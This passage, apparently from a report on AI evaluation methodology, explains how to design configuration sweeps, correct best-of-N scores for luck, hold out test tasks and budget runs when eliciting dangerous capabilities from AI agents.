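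Evaluators can save runs by testing a well-chosen fraction of the combinations. Three on-off factors have only eight combinations, and *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight to study three kinds of tool. With four factors, *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested half of the sixteen. With a well-chosen half, evaluators can measure each factor's own effect separately from interactions between pairs of factors. They can't separate all the pairwise interactions from one another, so they may see that some pair interacts without knowing which. The paper also tested the combination predicted to be best from the separate effects, because the chosen half did not include it. A dominance check needs that extra test too, since the predicted best combination may not be the one the evaluator presumed.

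Liu's data give some reason to think that testing a fraction of the combinations is enough. For the small model, adding up the separate effects of the five parts predicted the scores of left-out combinations better than a formula with interactions did. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the choice of parts hardly mattered, since all tested configurations scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 100-point scale.

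### Taking the best score and correcting for luck

If an evaluator tests several configurations and reports the best score, that score is usually too high. Suppose ten configurations are equally good, and each measured score has a standard error (its typical chance error) of 5 points, as with 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 7.7 points, above the true value. The average overstatement is 2.8 points with two configurations and 11.2 with fifty.

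Rerunning the winner on new tasks removes this bias, because the new error is as likely to be negative as positive. Rerunning it on the same tasks removes only the bias from random variation between runs, and the winner's original score may also be too high because those tasks happened to suit it.

Testing every configuration on the same tasks reduces the bias, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all the scores together. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the bias for public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew small random samples of a benchmark's tasks, found the leader in each sample, and measured how far the leader's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the scores of the leaders of SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks, 173 entries) were overstated by 0.9 points, and corrected them from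 79.2% to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, they chose the leader on half of the tasks and scored it on the other half. The average error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after.

Elicitation creates the same bias when evaluators adjust prompts on the tasks whose results they later report. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, recommend fixing a shortlist at the end of the search and doing the final measurement on separate tasks. They split those tasks repeatedly, using one part to choose from the shortlist and the other to score the choice. In their experiments, this procedure sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

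Liu's results show that chance can change which configuration looks best. One four-part scaffold scored 0.254 in the first sweep, compared with 0.210 for the full five-part scaffold, but over ten repetitions it averaged 0.170, compared with the full scaffold's 0.177. Finding that some smaller combination beat the full set is also weak evidence against dominance, because if all 32 combinations were equally good, the full set would come first only once in 32 times. The repeated comparison with the tools-only agent is better evidence, since that agent beat the full scaffold in eight of the ten repetitions.

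This kind of luck makes a safety test more cautious. If the best of ten scores is below the threshold, correcting it for luck won't change the verdict. If it is above, the evaluator should rerun the winning configuration before concluding that the model has crossed the threshold.

Taking the best result on each task needs a different treatment. If ten configurations each independently solve a task 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will solve it. An attacker who can reliably check the results can achieve that 65% success rate. But ten attempts with one configuration would do just as well, so the higher rate is no evidence that the configurations have different strengths.

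### Published checklists

AISI's checklist covers part of this. AISI also has its researchers set a suitable baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, and keep tuning data out of the final test. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government evaluators with ten members, including the US, Britain and the European Union, recommends similar steps. It suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. It also recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried and discarded, run several trials per task, and work out in advance how many tasks they need.

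That split leaves too few tasks for a reversal check on a small test. With 60 tasks, about 15 would be left for the final score, and finding no reversals in 15 tasks shows only that the reversal rate is below 18%. Keeping 60 tasks for the final score would take a suite of about 240. But NAAIMES says the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more. Its guidance covers automated tests in general and leaves most problems specific to agents to other documents.

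In dangerous capability testing, AISI comes closest to these checks. It now tests frontier models at several compute budgets and reports how reliably they succeed and how hard a task they can solve at each budget. Sun et al. and Starace used paired tasks and repeated attempts, but on ordinary work rather than attacks.

### What the checks cost

For one model and one danger, the four checks might look like this:

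| Check | Design | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 2 configurations × 60 tasks, then 7 doubtful tasks × 2 × 10 attempts | 260 |
| Ladder | 5 levels × 60 tasks × 3 attempts | 900 |
| Half of a four-factor design | 8 combinations × 60 tasks × 3 attempts | 1,440 |
| Best of ten | 10 configurations × 100 tasks, then the winner on 100 new tasks | 1,100 |

That makes 3,700 runs, about twelve times the 300 needed to test a single configuration but far fewer than the 18.4 million needed to test all of them. At $10 a run, the average AISI reported for hacking tasks, the 3,700 runs would cost about $37,000. Some runs can serve more than one check, because the presumed strongest configuration appears in several checks. Writing 100 new attack tasks may well cost more than running them.

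Laboratory trials with volunteers are much too expensive to repeat in this way, but the automated checks can at least help choose which configuration the volunteers get.

### Configurations nobody has thought of

All four checks compare only configurations that the evaluator has built. For example, testing every setting of CORE-Agent would not have shown that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve 16 more tasks in Claude Code.

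Even without any new ideas, the untested configurations probably include a better one. Suppose an evaluator tests ten configurations, and other people later build a hundred more of the same general kind. If nothing distinguishes the first ten in advance, each of the 110 is equally likely to be the best for the dangerous task, so the chance that the best one is untested is 100/110, or 91%. The evaluator's odds are better if its team is more skilled than the others, and the best untested configuration may be only slightly better than the best tested one. But a new kind of scaffold, like the one Project Naptime built for GPT-4 Turbo, could be much better.

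A second team can reduce this risk by building its own configurations without seeing the first team's. If the second team beats the first team's best score, and the lead holds up on new tasks, the earlier maximum was too low. If the second team fails, both teams may still have missed the same idea.
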